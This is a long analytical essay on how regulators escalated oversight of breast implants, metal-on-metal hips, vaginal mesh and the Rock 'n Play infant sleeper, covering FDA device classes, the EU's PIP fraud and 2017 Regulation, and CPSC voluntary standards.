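Surgeons began using silicone breast implants in 1962. By the late 1990s, between 1.5 and 2 million American women had received implants, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999).

On July 23, 1976, eight weeks after the device law passed, FDA's panel of outside experts recommended class II for breast implants, according to FDA's *Timeline of Breast Implant Activities* (2004). Doctors and scientists soon disagreed with the panel. *The History of the FDA & Breast Implants*, an advocacy group's account, traces their concerns to an advisory meeting in 1978 and argues that most of the risks that later took silicone implants off the market were known or suspected by the early 1980s. In January 1982 FDA proposed class III, citing injuries in the medical literature. It did not issue the final rule until June 1988, and the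 law then gave makers another 30 months before FDA could demand their data.

A different cancer concern arose in early 1989, when an unpublished study showed that the polyurethane foam coating on some implants could break down, under heat and strong alkali, into a chemical that causes cancer in animals. The manufacturer withdrew those implants. FDA's panel later judged that the cancer risk, if any, was small and probably less than the risk of surgery to remove the implants.

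FDA proposed its demand for data in May 1990. That December, a CBS television program featured women who blamed their implants for autoimmune disease, and a House subcommittee held a hearing. FDA issued the final demand in April 1991, with applications due on July 9. In August, it found that three companies' applications contained too little data even for a full review. Its panel agreed in November that the data were insufficient but voted unanimously to keep the implants available while companies collected more, because women needed them for reconstruction after surgery.

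A San Francisco jury then awarded $7.3 million to a woman who had sued Dow Corning, a leading maker. On January 6, 1992, FDA asked surgeons and companies to temporarily stop using silicone gel implants. When the panel met again in February, it saw reports of autoimmune disease, evidence that some early models leaked excessively, and material that the companies had left out of their applications. In April FDA limited silicone gel implants to clinical studies for women having a breast reconstructed or a ruptured implant replaced. Women who wanted breast enlargement could no longer get the implants, apart from the few whom FDA planned to admit to later trials.

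Reports of injury increased with news coverage. From 1973 to mid-January 1992, consumers and health professionals sent FDA 379 voluntary reports through its product-problem system. Manufacturers and importers, who had to report, sent 94,120 between the end of 1984 and 1995, including 83,069 from 1992 to 1994. In 1992, reports of general health complaints briefly outnumbered those of ruptures and other local problems. The Institute of Medicine warned that such counts could not show how often problems occurred, because publicity and letter-writing campaigns inflated some kinds of complaint while other problems went unreported.

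Congress had asked for the Institute's study. The 13-member committee reviewed almost 1,200 sources and reported in June 1999 that the evidence was insufficient to link implants to autoimmune or other systemic disease. Local complications were the main safety problem. Rupture, infection, pain, and hard scar tissue around the implant often led to further operations. Some women with implants were very ill, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Information for Women About the Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (2000), but the committee found no evidence that the implants had caused their illnesses. It relied heavily on large studies published since the early 1990s, which means FDA had acted on the main fear, that implants caused systemic disease, before much of the evidence against it appeared.

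Whether FDA was wrong in 1992 depends on what one thinks class III is for. The law required makers to show that their implants were safe, and after nearly 30 years of sales they could not. FDA did not need to prove that silicone caused disease. But it kept the restriction on cosmetic use for 14 years, seven of them after the Institute's report. The companies caused some of that delay, since Inamed, the first to reapply, waited until December 2002.

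The panel backed Inamed's silicone implant by nine to six in 2003, but FDA turned the application down a few months later. In 2005, the panel opposed Inamed's updated application by five to four and backed one from its rival Mentor by seven to two, according to FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*. Silicone returned in November 2006, when FDA approved both. As one condition, Mentor had to enroll more than 40,000 women and follow them for ten years to look for rare harms, according to FDA's *Mentor MemoryGel*.

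### The lymphoma nobody was looking for

In 1997 two doctors published a case of anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, that had developed next to a woman's saline-filled implant. This single case had little effect on the debate. Two years later Stuart Bondurant, who chaired the Institute's committee, gave a fair account of the evidence at the time. He said the committee had found "no definite evidence linking breast implants to cancer," as CancerNetwork's *IOM Finds No Link Between Silicone Implants and Cancer* reported.

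FDA announced a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma in January 2011, after more cases had accumulated. The same year it reassured women that the complication rate for implants was no higher than expected, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Breast Implants*. The cases turned out to be concentrated among women whose implants had a textured surface. Makers had introduced texturing partly to prevent hard scar tissue, a long-standing complaint, so an attempt to fix that complication probably contributed to the cancer. By July 2019 FDA knew of 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide. Allergan, which had taken over Inamed, recalled its Biocell textured implants at FDA's request. These were class III devices with premarket approval.

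The approval studies were unlikely to detect this cancer. Estimates of the risk to women with textured implants range from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 30,000, and the cancer usually appears years after surgery. The main trials behind the 2006 approvals enrolled about a thousand women or fewer. Even a study that followed 40,000 women with textured implants for long enough would probably find only one to ten cases. Mentor's large study fell well short of those conditions because many participants had smooth implants and, by 2011, the company had three-year data on only about a fifth of all participants.

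The FDA restricted silicone implants amid fears of autoimmune disease that later studies did not support. Doctors identified the cancer through case reports on products that were already in the strictest tier. Reclassification still helped, because companies had to start measuring ruptures and repeat operations. But premarket review tends to find harms that are common or already suspected.

### Metal-on-metal hips

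Most artificial hips pair a metal or ceramic ball with a plastic socket. In metal-on-metal hips, both surfaces are metal, usually a cobalt-chromium alloy. Surgeons hoped these hips would suit young, active patients. But as the surfaces rub, they shed metal ions and very fine particles, which can damage the tissue around the joint and lead to a revision, a second operation to replace the implant.

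In 1982 an expert panel thought FDA knew enough to write a performance standard for these hips, which would have put them in class II. FDA disagreed and put them in class III five years later. In August 2001 another panel voted five to two against a petition to move them down to class II. According to FDA's 2013 proposal in the Federal Register, the panel thought companies had not followed enough patients for long enough, and that nobody knew what such small particles did in the body. The panel also doubted the machines companies used to simulate wear.

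FDA rejected the petition in 2002. A second petition arrived in 2005, and FDA was still considering it in October 2008. Throughout this period the hips stayed in class III without having to meet its main requirement. FDA had concluded that it knew too little about these hips to put them in class II, but it kept clearing them through 510(k), the route that class II devices use. GAO found that FDA cleared 20 submissions for them this way in fiscal years 2003 to 2007.

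The ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, was one of the hips that came through 510(k). DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after British data suggested that about one patient in eight needed revision surgery within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one.

The wider evidence came mostly from national registries, which track every joint replacement in a country. In Australia's registry, 6.3% of metal-on-metal hips needed revision surgery within seven years, compared with 3.7% to 4.2% for other kinds. Britain's regulator issued several alerts in 2010. In May 2011 FDA ordered the five companies selling metal-on-metal total hips in the United States to study how their patients fared. In January 2013 it proposed to require approval applications, explaining that laboratory tests could understate wear by a factor of ten.

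Six of the nine commenters generally agreed with FDA, according to FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016). Several commenters wanted the hip implants taken off the market immediately. FDA answered that any maker that missed the deadline would have to stop selling them.

Another commenter asked FDA to confirm that patients with hips cleared through 510(k) could still sue. FDA declined to take a position, but its answer described how premarket approval, the top tier, limits lawsuits. In 1996 the Supreme Court let patients bring state-law claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, because that process imposed no specific federal requirements on its design. In 2008 it blocked such claims over a device with premarket approval, because FDA had held the maker to the design it approved. Moving a device up to premarket approval can therefore give future patients better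 evidence about the device but weaken their right to sue.

FDA issued the final order on February 18, 2016, with applications due by May 18. It had expected about seven applications. No metal-on-metal total hip is approved in the United States today, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, although two resurfacing devices are, which cap the thigh bone instead of replacing its head. Most surgeons had already abandoned the total hips by 2016, and DePuy had said in 2013 that it would stop selling them. About 500,000 Americans had received one by then, so the order did more to keep the hips from coming back than to protect those patients.

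Clinical trials might have exposed a hip as bad as the ASR earlier, because they would have tested it in real patients. Makers have since examined more than 2,000 failed hips for FDA and found more wear than the tests submitted for clearance had predicted. But a trial of a few hundred people over two years could easily have missed the gap between 4% and 6% that the Australian registry found after seven years.

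| United States | Silicone breast implants | Metal-on-metal total hips |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1962 | Before 1976 |
| First official warning | January 1982 at the latest | May 2011 at the latest |
| Proposal for class III | January 19, 1982 | July 2, 1982 |
| Proposal to demand approval applications | May 17, 1990 | January 18, 2013 |
| Stricter duties bind | July 9, 1991 | May 18, 2016 |

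Class III brought its full duties only after a second decision, so each device has two proposal dates. Those duties applied to the breast implants nine and a half years after the first proposal and about 14 months after the second. For the hip implants, the gaps were almost 34 years and about 40 months.

### Europe's first moves, and the PIP fraud

The European Union has no equivalent of the FDA for devices. Makers choose and pay a notified body, a company that national authorities have authorized to assess products. If the product passes, the maker can put a CE mark on it and sell it across the Union. The device classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III.

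Before the 2017 reform, the European system was faster than the American one and less open. In one study that Kramer and colleagues reviewed, 23 devices had been approved in both places, on average about three and a half years earlier in Europe. Of seven devices that the FDA had rejected, five had European approval. When other researchers asked makers of recalled devices for their pre-sale data, only 2% supplied any.

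France and Britain pressed for stricter treatment of implants. A directive of February 2003 moved breast implants from class IIb to class III, effective September 1 of that year, and makers had until March 2004 to have existing models reassessed. A second directive, in August 2005, did the same for hip, knee and shoulder replacements, partly because surgeons were giving them to younger patients, who needed them to last longer. It applied from September 2007, but makers of joints already on sale had until 2009 or 2010 to comply. Many metal-on-metal hips could therefore keep their old certificates until about the time DePuy recalled its ASR hip.

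In class III, a notified body had to examine the design file for each product as well as the maker's quality system. These checks did not prevent fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its silicone implants with a cheap industrial gel, while its paperwork described an approved medical one. Its German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, checked the paperwork and announced its visits in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. In March 2010, French inspectors following up surgeons' reports of ruptures found the industrial gel. Several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A British review in 2012 found that the implants were considerably more likely to rupture than other brands, but found no sign that the gel was toxic. In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison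 for fraud.

Europe had moved breast implants to its strictest risk category about six and a half years before the inspectors found the gel, and PIP had kept its certificate throughout. In a stricter category, makers must provide more evidence about the product they describe. Catching a maker that sells a different product takes surprise inspections and tests of implants taken from the shelf, and European law did not clearly require notified bodies to do either.

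RAPS's *US Regulators Approve Fourth Breast Implant Product* pointed out that American women escaped the PIP scandal partly by luck. FDA's restriction on silicone gel kept PIP's gel implants off the US market from 1992, but PIP sold saline implants there after FDA cleared them through 510(k) in 1996. When FDA required approval applications for saline implants in 1999, PIP had to submit its data, and in March 2000 the panel recommended rejecting PIP's application while backing two competitors. Requiring premarket approval for a type of implant that had long been cleared by equivalence therefore kept out a bad manufacturer, though for reasons unrelated to the later fraud.

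### The 2017 Regulation and its postponements

The PIP scandal helped push the European Commission to propose a new device law in September 2012. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2017, moved many types of device into higher risk classes at once, including spinal disc replacements and much medical software. It required notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least every five years, and set stricter standards for the bodies themselves. Unlike the 1976 US law, it did not let old devices stay on sale indefinitely. Every device above the lowest tier needed a new certificate under the new rules, originally by 2024.

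The notified bodies had to qualify again before they could issue those certificates, and only about 20 had done so when the Regulation began to apply in May 2021, compared with roughly 80 under the old system a decade earlier. By October 2022 makers had filed about 8,100 applications and received just under 2,000 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Hospitals and doctors warned that they would lose devices they relied on, especially for children and rare diseases, because some makers would rather drop a low-selling product than pay to certify it again.

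Lawmakers postponed the Regulation several times:

- In December 2019, they gave many class I devices that were moving up a class until May 2024.
- In April 2020, early in the pandemic, they moved the general start date from May 2020 to May 2021.
- In March 2023, they gave class III devices and many other implants with old certificates until the end of 2027, and most remaining devices until the end of 2028, provided that makers applied for new certificates in time.

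The extension prevented shortages, but it lets an implant certified under the rules that PIP exploited stay on sale until the end of 2027, more than 17 years after the inspectors found the gel. It also gave more time to makers that had waited, so those that had paid early for new certificates gained little.

By 2025 about 50 notified bodies had qualified, but industry and several governments still wanted the rules changed. On December 16, 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the fixed five-year life of certificates, simplify evidence requirements for well-established devices, and move some devices back to lower risk classes, including some software and reusable surgical instruments. A month earlier it had proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The 2017 device classes and the 2027 and 2028 deadlines remain law until both the European Parliament and the Council, which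 represents the member states, adopt changes to the device rules.

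## Vaginal mesh: from moderate-risk device to withdrawal from sale, 2002 to 2019

Breast implants and metal hips were already in class III when FDA demanded evidence from their makers. Vaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse was in class II, so FDA first had to justify moving it. It warned doctors about the mesh in October 2008, moved it to class III in January 2016 and ordered the last products off the market in April 2019.

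Prolapse happens when the tissue holding a woman's bladder, uterus or rectum in place weakens, often because of childbirth, and the organ bulges into the vagina. Between 30% and 50% of women develop some prolapse, but only about 2% get symptoms, according to FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011). Pelvic exercises or a removable support help some of them. Others have surgery, traditionally a native-tissue repair, in which the surgeon folds and stitches the patient's own tissue. These repairs don't always last, so manufacturers sold mesh, usually a porous sheet of polypropylene plastic, as a way to make them last longer. The surgeon implants the mesh through the vagina to reinforce the weakened wall, and the patient's tissue grows into it.

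Sometimes the mesh wears through the vaginal wall, or less often into the bladder or rectum. Doctors call this erosion or exposure, and it can cause infection, bleeding, lasting pain and painful sex. Tissue grows into the mesh, so surgeons may need several operations to remove it and may never get all of it out.

### Clearance without clinical trials

Surgeons have repaired hernias with mesh since the 1950s, and in the 1970s gynecologists began placing hernia mesh through the abdomen to treat prolapse. FDA put surgical mesh in class II in 1988. In the 1990s gynecologists started cutting the mesh to shape and inserting it through the vagina, and manufacturers then designed products for that use. From 1992 FDA cleared mesh for prolapse under the same classification as hernia mesh, according to the Federal Register (2016).

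The first pre-shaped mesh for the pelvis was Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling, which FDA cleared in 1996 for stress incontinence, the leaking of urine when a woman coughs, strains or exercises. Boston Scientific recalled it in 1999 after many patients had complications, including erosion. By then FDA had cleared other slings by comparison with ProteGen, and it cleared later products by comparison with those slings. The recall undid none of these clearances. ProteGen also remained a valid comparison, because under the device law a product loses that status only if FDA removes it from the market or a court rules against it, and Boston Scientific had withdrawn ProteGen on its own.

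In 2002 FDA cleared Gynemesh PS, a product of Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon division and the first mesh pre-shaped for prolapse. The first kits that included tools for inserting and anchoring the mesh followed in 2004. Surgeons guide the long needles in such kits mostly by touch, because they can't see where the mesh is going.

Makers supported their applications with laboratory and animal tests of the mesh's strength and how the body tolerated the material. FDA did not ask for clinical studies, according to its *Surgical Mesh for Treatment of Women with Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2011), a briefing for its outside experts. The agency cleared 168 applications for prolapse and incontinence mesh between 1992 and 2010, and 85 of them covered prolapse. Each comparison with an earlier mesh was plausible, since a new mesh usually resembled the one before it. But hernia mesh lies under the skin and muscle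 of the abdomen, while vaginal mesh lies behind a thin wall that surgeons can't fully sterilize, and makers did not have to find out whether that difference affected patients.

### From "rare" to "not rare"

On October 20, 2008, FDA (2008) told doctors that nine manufacturers had sent it more than 1,000 reports over three years of complications from mesh used to treat prolapse and incontinence. It described the complications as "rare" but potentially serious. The reports could not show that complications were rare, because FDA did not compare them with the number of operations. Government patient-safety officials still repeated the word six months later in an alert, *Transvaginal Placement of Surgical Mesh* (2009).

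FDA received another 2,874 reports from 2008 to 2010, of which 1,503 concerned prolapse, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. Seven of the prolapse reports described deaths. FDA linked three of these deaths to the operation, two from a perforated bowel and one from bleeding, and attributed the other four to medical complications not directly related to placing the mesh.

This time FDA also reviewed the published studies. On July 13, 2011, it announced that serious complications were "NOT rare" after all. It based this on 110 studies of 11,785 women, about 10% of whom had mesh erosion within a year of surgery. It also said that vaginal mesh had not clearly improved results over native-tissue repair.

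### How much the reports missed

FDA's 2011 documents allow a rough estimate of how many injuries went unreported. American surgeons performed about 300,000 prolapse operations in 2010. Industry estimates suggested that a third used mesh and that three-quarters of those were done through the vagina, which makes about 75,000 vaginal mesh operations. If 10% led to an erosion, that year's operations alone would have caused about 7,500.

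From 2008 to 2010, FDA received 528 reports of erosion with prolapse mesh. If surgeons operated at the same rate in all three years, about one erosion in 40 was reported to FDA. Many erosions are mild, and doctors can treat some with a cream, but 56% of women whose synthetic mesh eroded needed surgery to cut it out. Even if every report had concerned one of those women, FDA would have heard about only one in 25 of them.

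Manufacturers filed 1,419 of the 1,503 prolapse reports. Doctors and others reporting voluntarily filed 83. Hospitals, which must report deaths and serious injuries, filed at most one. Manufacturers must report the injuries they learn about, but a surgeon who removes an eroded mesh has no duty to tell the manufacturer or FDA. The patient may also have gone to a different surgeon than the one who implanted the mesh.

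Between 2011 and 2013, FDA received 19,043 reports about prolapse mesh, according to FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014). That is nearly 13 times the number for the previous three years. Injuries probably did not rise nearly that fast. More likely, FDA's announcement and the lawsuits that followed prompted women and their lawyers to report old injuries, as news coverage had done for breast implants. The count was therefore far too low in 2008, when FDA was relying on it, and after 2011 it was a poor measure of whether the problem was getting worse.

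### The September 2011 panel

At a meeting on September 8 and 9, 2011, FDA staff told the agency's panel of outside experts that 510(k) review was no longer suitable for vaginal prolapse mesh. That review compares a new mesh with an older mesh, so it can't show whether either is better than no mesh. The staff wanted randomized trials comparing mesh with native-tissue repair.

FDA staff accepted that surgeons' skill might matter but doubted that poor training explained the mesh injuries, since several trials with high erosion rates had used surgeons with advanced training in the procedure. The panel still recommended training and credentials for surgeons, along with a compulsory registry of implants. Its consensus was also that vaginal prolapse mesh belonged in class III and that each product should be tested against native-tissue repair.

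The panel and FDA's staff both wanted incontinence slings to stay in class II, although slings are often made of the same plastic as prolapse mesh and FDA had received almost as many reports about them. But surgeons performed more than 200,000 sling operations in 2010, against about 100,000 prolapse operations with mesh, so FDA received more than twice as many reports per operation for prolapse mesh.

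The main difference between incontinence slings and prolapse mesh was the trial evidence. Both had reached the market without clinical studies, but FDA's literature review later found 82 randomized trials that included an incontinence mesh, compared with 22 for prolapse mesh. The results for slings were mostly good, since they worked about as well as older, more invasive operations and about 2% of women had a mesh erosion in the first year.

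FDA's staff acknowledged that few of these trials followed women for more than three years, and that serious complications occurred. The staff were less sure about mini-slings, a newer type that needs only one incision, and FDA ordered seven makers to study them. FDA's mesh timeline says the agency concluded in 2024 that mini-slings were as effective as ordinary slings over three years, with similar complications.

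### Studies ordered, products dropped

On January 3, 2012, FDA began ordering makers of vaginal prolapse mesh to study the products they were already selling, with up to three years of follow-up. By May 2014 it had issued 126 orders to 33 makers. Most makers stopped selling the products instead. Johnson & Johnson announced in 2012 that it would drop four mesh products, including its Prolift prolapse kit, for what it called commercial reasons. In January 2016, Clinica's *PMA Mandate Set For Pelvic Organ Prolapse Transvaginal Mesh* named four remaining makers: Boston Scientific, ACell, Coloplast and American Medical Systems. By April 2019 only Boston Scientific and Coloplast were left.

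The orders therefore took most vaginal prolapse mesh off the market before any stricter legal duties applied, but they produced little evidence. FDA received final results from only three studies, two by Boston Scientific and one by Coloplast, so women with other companies' mesh never got the answers the orders were supposed to provide.

### The 2014 proposal and its critics

On May 1, 2014, FDA published proposals to move the mesh to class III and to require premarket approval applications. It received about 200 comments on the move, which *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016) summarizes without naming the commenters. Some raised several points, so the counts overlap. About 70 came from patients or relatives describing injuries. Around 50 called for a ban, recall or suspension of all surgical mesh, and about as many wanted FDA to move incontinence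 and hernia mesh to a higher class as well. About 20 said that surgeons had not explained the risks or had not told patients they would be getting mesh.

Few commenters wanted anything to stay in class II:

- About five asked FDA to leave incontinence mesh and abdominal prolapse mesh there. FDA replied that its proposal did not cover either.
- One wanted an exemption for grafts made from animal or human tissue without chemical crosslinking, a treatment that makes the material last longer in the body. The commenter argued that FDA had cited few studies of these grafts and sent 18 publications. FDA found that six of them covered fewer than 15 patients and only three were randomized trials against native-tissue repair. It refused the exemption because the evidence did not show that the grafts were any safer than synthetic mesh.

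Another commenter disputed FDA's evidence rather than asking for an exemption, arguing that newer products and better surgical training had reduced complications and citing exposure rates of 0% to 8%. FDA replied that 31 of the 43 reports the commenter sent were conference abstracts or posters, and that only one of the full papers compared mesh with native-tissue repair. In that study, mesh gave better anatomical results but did not improve quality of life significantly more than native-tissue repair, and the women who received it lost more blood and stayed longer in the hospital. Someone else objected that FDA was making definite statements about risks and benefits while admitting that it needed more studies. FDA answered that it had called its conclusions tentative.

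FDA also refused to ban the mesh. It thought that some women with severe or recurrent prolapse might benefit and that more clinical data could show which ones. The move to class III became final on January 5, 2016.

### Thirty months, then an order to stop selling

For a type of device that was on sale before 1976, the law gives makers until 90 days after FDA demands applications, or about 30 months after the move to class III, whichever is later, to file them. Vaginal mesh counted as one of these older types because its classification went back to hernia mesh. It could therefore stay on sale without an application until July 5, 2018, and after that while FDA reviewed one. Two commenters asked for the requirement to take effect immediately, but FDA said it had no power to shorten the period. Another worried that 30 months would be too short for studies already under way, but FDA thought it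 was long enough to collect the one year of results it expected.

In July 2018 FDA ordered the last maker of mesh for prolapse of the rectum to stop selling it. Boston Scientific had applied for approval of two other products, and Coloplast of one. In February 2019 FDA convened another panel, which concluded that mesh should work better than native-tissue repair after 36 months and be about as safe. The companies had some reason to think the standard had changed, because FDA (2014) had asked for at least one year of results in an application, with longer follow-up after approval. But FDA's staff had told the 2011 panel that new mesh should have to work better than native-tissue repair, so the need to show an advantage should not have surprised the companies.

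On April 16, 2019, FDA rejected all three applications and ordered both companies to stop selling the products immediately. For the products to stay on the market, FDA wanted evidence that they "worked better than surgery without the use of mesh" (American Hospital Association, 2019). The companies had ten days to submit withdrawal plans.

| Date | Event | Time since previous date |
|---|---|---|
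| 2002 | First sale of mesh shaped for prolapse | |
| October 20, 2008 | First official warning | About 6 years |
| May 1, 2014 | Formal proposal | 5 years 6 months |
| July 5, 2018 | Stricter duties bind | 4 years 2 months |

The stricter duties arrived about 16 years after the first sale, 26 years after FDA first cleared mesh for prolapse in 1992, and nearly ten years after the first warning. FDA's 2011 review of the published studies, which the panel endorsed two months later, triggered the change. FDA then took two years and eight months to publish a proposal, in which it said it knew of no new information that would change the panel's recommendation. The final order took another 20 months, and the statutory period for applications took 30 more.

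### Lawsuits

Women filed more than 100,000 lawsuits over pelvic mesh for prolapse and incontinence in a federal court in West Virginia alone, and manufacturers paid billions of dollars to settle claims. The products' Class II status helped make these lawsuits possible, because premarket approval would have blocked most of the state-law claims.

In 2013 a jury in that court awarded $2 million to Donna Cisson, a woman injured by C.R. Bard's Avaulta prolapse mesh. The judge had not let Bard tell the jury that FDA had cleared the product, because clearance showed only that it was equivalent to another device. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in January 2016, nine days after FDA moved prolapse mesh to class III. FDA's warnings also became part of the litigation, and a document from a Fourth Circuit case reproduces the 2008 notice.

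FDA's staff were already arguing for class III in September 2011, before any of the large verdicts. The lawsuits are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the 2016 orders, although the law firm Knobbe Martens suggested that the orders may have been a response to them. Lawsuits probably had more effect on the manufacturers, because they added to the cost of staying in a market where FDA was also demanding expensive studies. The effects of the lawsuits and FDA's demands are hard to separate, since both pressures grew quickly after 2011.

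### What earlier trials could have shown

Mesh erosion, unlike breast implant lymphoma, was common enough that a small trial could have revealed it before the first kits went on sale. If 10% of women have an erosion within a year, there is about a 96% chance that a study following 30 women for that long will include at least one case. Cheryl Iglesia, a Washington surgeon, and her colleagues began a randomized trial of mesh kits in 2007 and stopped it early, with 65 women enrolled, because nearly 16% of those with mesh had erosions.

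Comparing the total burden of complications would have taken a larger trial. FDA cited a review that compared three operations for prolapse of the top of the vagina:

| | Vaginal mesh | Abdominal mesh | Native-tissue repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women studied | 3,425 | 5,639 | 7,827 |
| Average follow-up | 17 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| Further surgery for complications | 7.2% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

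The review pooled separate studies, so the three groups of women may have differed in other ways. But vaginal mesh had the most repeat surgery despite the shortest follow-up, so longer studies might have shown a wider gap. A manufacturer could have run a trial. If the true rates were 7.2% and 1.9%, a trial with about 240 women in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

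Showing whether the mesh worked would have been harder, because the answer depended on how researchers defined success. Most trials counted an operation as successful only if it restored nearly perfect anatomy. By that definition, mesh often did better than native-tissue repair for bladder prolapse, the most studied kind. But many women with less than perfect anatomy have no symptoms. When researchers reanalyzed one trial and counted any prolapse that stayed at or above the vaginal opening as a success, mesh no longer did better. Women's quality of life also improved about equally with either operation.

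One review found that grafts reduced the symptoms and recurrence of bladder prolapse, but that 11% of women with permanent mesh had mesh exposure. If a company had run a trial in 2002, it would probably have measured anatomy and might have won approval with a warning about exposure. Surgeons could then at least have told patients that the risk was about one in ten.

Boston Scientific's three-year results came out in 2021 and Coloplast's in 2022. FDA reported that in both companies' studies, mesh and native-tissue repair had similar effectiveness and safety. RAPS's *FDA affirms increased risk with pelvic mesh products* reported that Boston Scientific's results showed a higher risk of exposure and erosion with mesh. A repair without mesh can't cause either complication, so mesh exposed women to an extra risk without an extra benefit. By then, surgeons had been implanting mesh designed for prolapse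 for about 20 years.

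## Infant sleepers, magnets and table saws: consumer goods under voluntary standards, 2003 to 2026

Makers of most household goods can sell a new product without a regulator's permission, whereas makers of vaginal mesh needed FDA clearance, though the review was light. In October 2009 the toy company Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play, a cradle that held a sleeping baby at a 30-degree slope, without having to show the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) that babies could sleep in it safely.

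A voluntary standard works as a low tier for household goods, and the Commission has often taken a decade or more to move a product to a higher one.

### Why the Commission starts from voluntary standards

In 1981 Congress replaced the Consumer Product Safety Act's procedure for developing standards and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to rely on voluntary ones, according to CustomsMobile's notes on the statute. Voluntary standards can draw on engineers who know how their products fail, and committees can revise them quickly. ASTM International, a private body that publishes many American safety standards, revised its standard for inclined sleepers four times in 2016 and 2017, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021). The Commission took more than four years to turn its first proposal for the same products into a rule.

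If the Commission wants a mandatory standard, it must publish the proposed text with a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, under the U.S. Code. It then has to estimate the risk of injury, the number of products the rule would cover and the public's need for them. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), a decision striking down one of the Commission's rules, Judge David Ebel explained that it must also reach several conclusions:

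- The rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, and is in the public interest.
- Its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.
- It is the least burdensome requirement that would reduce the risk enough.

The Commission must also show that any existing voluntary standard is inadequate. The tests for moving a drug or device into a stricter category don't include cost, so a manufacturer has more grounds for challenging a consumer product rule.

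Congress made an exception in 2008, after recalls of millions of toys and cribs. Under section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, the Commission must issue mandatory standards for durable baby products such as cribs and bassinets. It can copy the voluntary standard or write a stricter one if that would further reduce injuries, and it doesn't have to make the usual findings about costs.

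### Section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the 1972 Act limits what the Commission can say about a named product. The Commission can't publish a company's own report of a dangerous product unless it has sued the company, accepted its plan for fixing the problem, obtained its permission or found that public health and safety requires disclosure. Before it releases other information that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally give the company 15 days to comment and make sure the information is accurate and fair. The company can sue to block the release.

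Manufacturers have a reasonable case for some protection, since an injury report may not show that the product caused the injury. A company may also report more candidly if the report stays confidential. But *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a House Committee on Oversight and Reform staff report on the Rock 'n Play, found that no other federal safety agency works under such a restriction on disclosure. A former head of the highway safety agency told Consumer Reports that his agency could get millions of deadly Takata airbags recalled because it was free to share what it knew.

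### The Rock 'n Play

Linda Chapman, a Fisher-Price designer, proposed the Rock 'n Play in 2008. Years earlier, her son's pediatrician had suggested raising the boy's head to help him sleep, and some doctors then believed that a slope prevented acid reflux. The American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended since at least 2005 that babies sleep on their backs on a firm crib mattress, and according to a 2006 study, babies sleeping in car seats could have dangerous breathing problems.

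In October 2008 Fisher-Price's own safety committee rated the design "unacceptable" until the company could be sure it held babies in a proper position. Nobody on the committee had medical training. Kitty Pilarz, who chaired it, later told congressional staff that she had seen no research showing a 30-degree slope was safe, and that researchers generally study hazards, not safety. The company consulted one doctor, a family physician, who said the slope was fine. It also had parents try the product at home with 62 babies, which Pilarz described as more testing than usual.

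In 2010 the Commission proposed a bassinet standard that would have limited the sleep surface to a five-degree slope. Fisher-Price objected that the limit would ban products that did not present the risks the rule targeted, and that some parents wanted a slope. The Commission agreed to leave inclined sleepers out and suggested that ASTM write a separate standard for them. Like electronic cigarettes, Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play sleeper did not fit an existing category, so the company had no mandatory limit to meet.

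Mike Steinwachs, a Fisher-Price engineer, led the ASTM committee that wrote the new standard. ASTM caps manufacturers at half of a committee's members, but consultants and testing laboratories that depend on manufacturers for business don't count toward the cap. The committee's standard, published in May 2015, set the maximum slope at 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's. ASTM kept no written record of the reason for that limit. Commission officials recalled that early discussions had started from the 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a safety margin.

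In April 2017 the Commission proposed to make that standard mandatory with one small change. It knew of 14 deaths in inclined sleep products of all brands but believed the standard dealt with the main hazards. If the Commission had finished that rule, federal law would have permitted the Rock 'n Play's slope.

### What the company and the Commission knew

In June 2010 an Australian regulator told Fisher-Price that promoting the product for sleep conflicted with accepted practice. In 2011 Health Canada would not let the company call it a sleeper, and British midwives advised using it for no more than two hours a day. Roy Benaroch, a pediatrician, wrote in February 2013 that using it routinely for sleep was "unsafe." Fisher-Price replied that the product met all applicable standards, which was true because no standard limited its slope.

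After Canada objected, Fisher-Price tested another name. It showed the product to 327 expectant mothers, and those who had not heard of it were significantly more interested in buying a "Sleeper" than a "Soother." Fisher-Price withdrew the product from Canada and kept selling it as a sleeper in the United States.

The number of deaths that each side knew about, or made public, grew as follows:

| Date | Deaths | Who knew |
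|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 1 | Fisher-Price |
| April 2017 | 14, in inclined sleepers of all brands | The Commission, in a public notice |
| February 2018 | 14 | Fisher-Price |
| February 2018 | 17 | The Commission's staff |
| April 5, 2019 | 10 since 2015, after babies rolled over | The public |
| April 12, 2019 | More than 30 | The public |

The Commission asked Fisher-Price for a full report on February 6, 2018. The company answered that many of the babies who died had rolled over or had extra bedding with them, and it denied that the product had caused any death. That April its consultants presented calculations that the risk of death was lower in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet.

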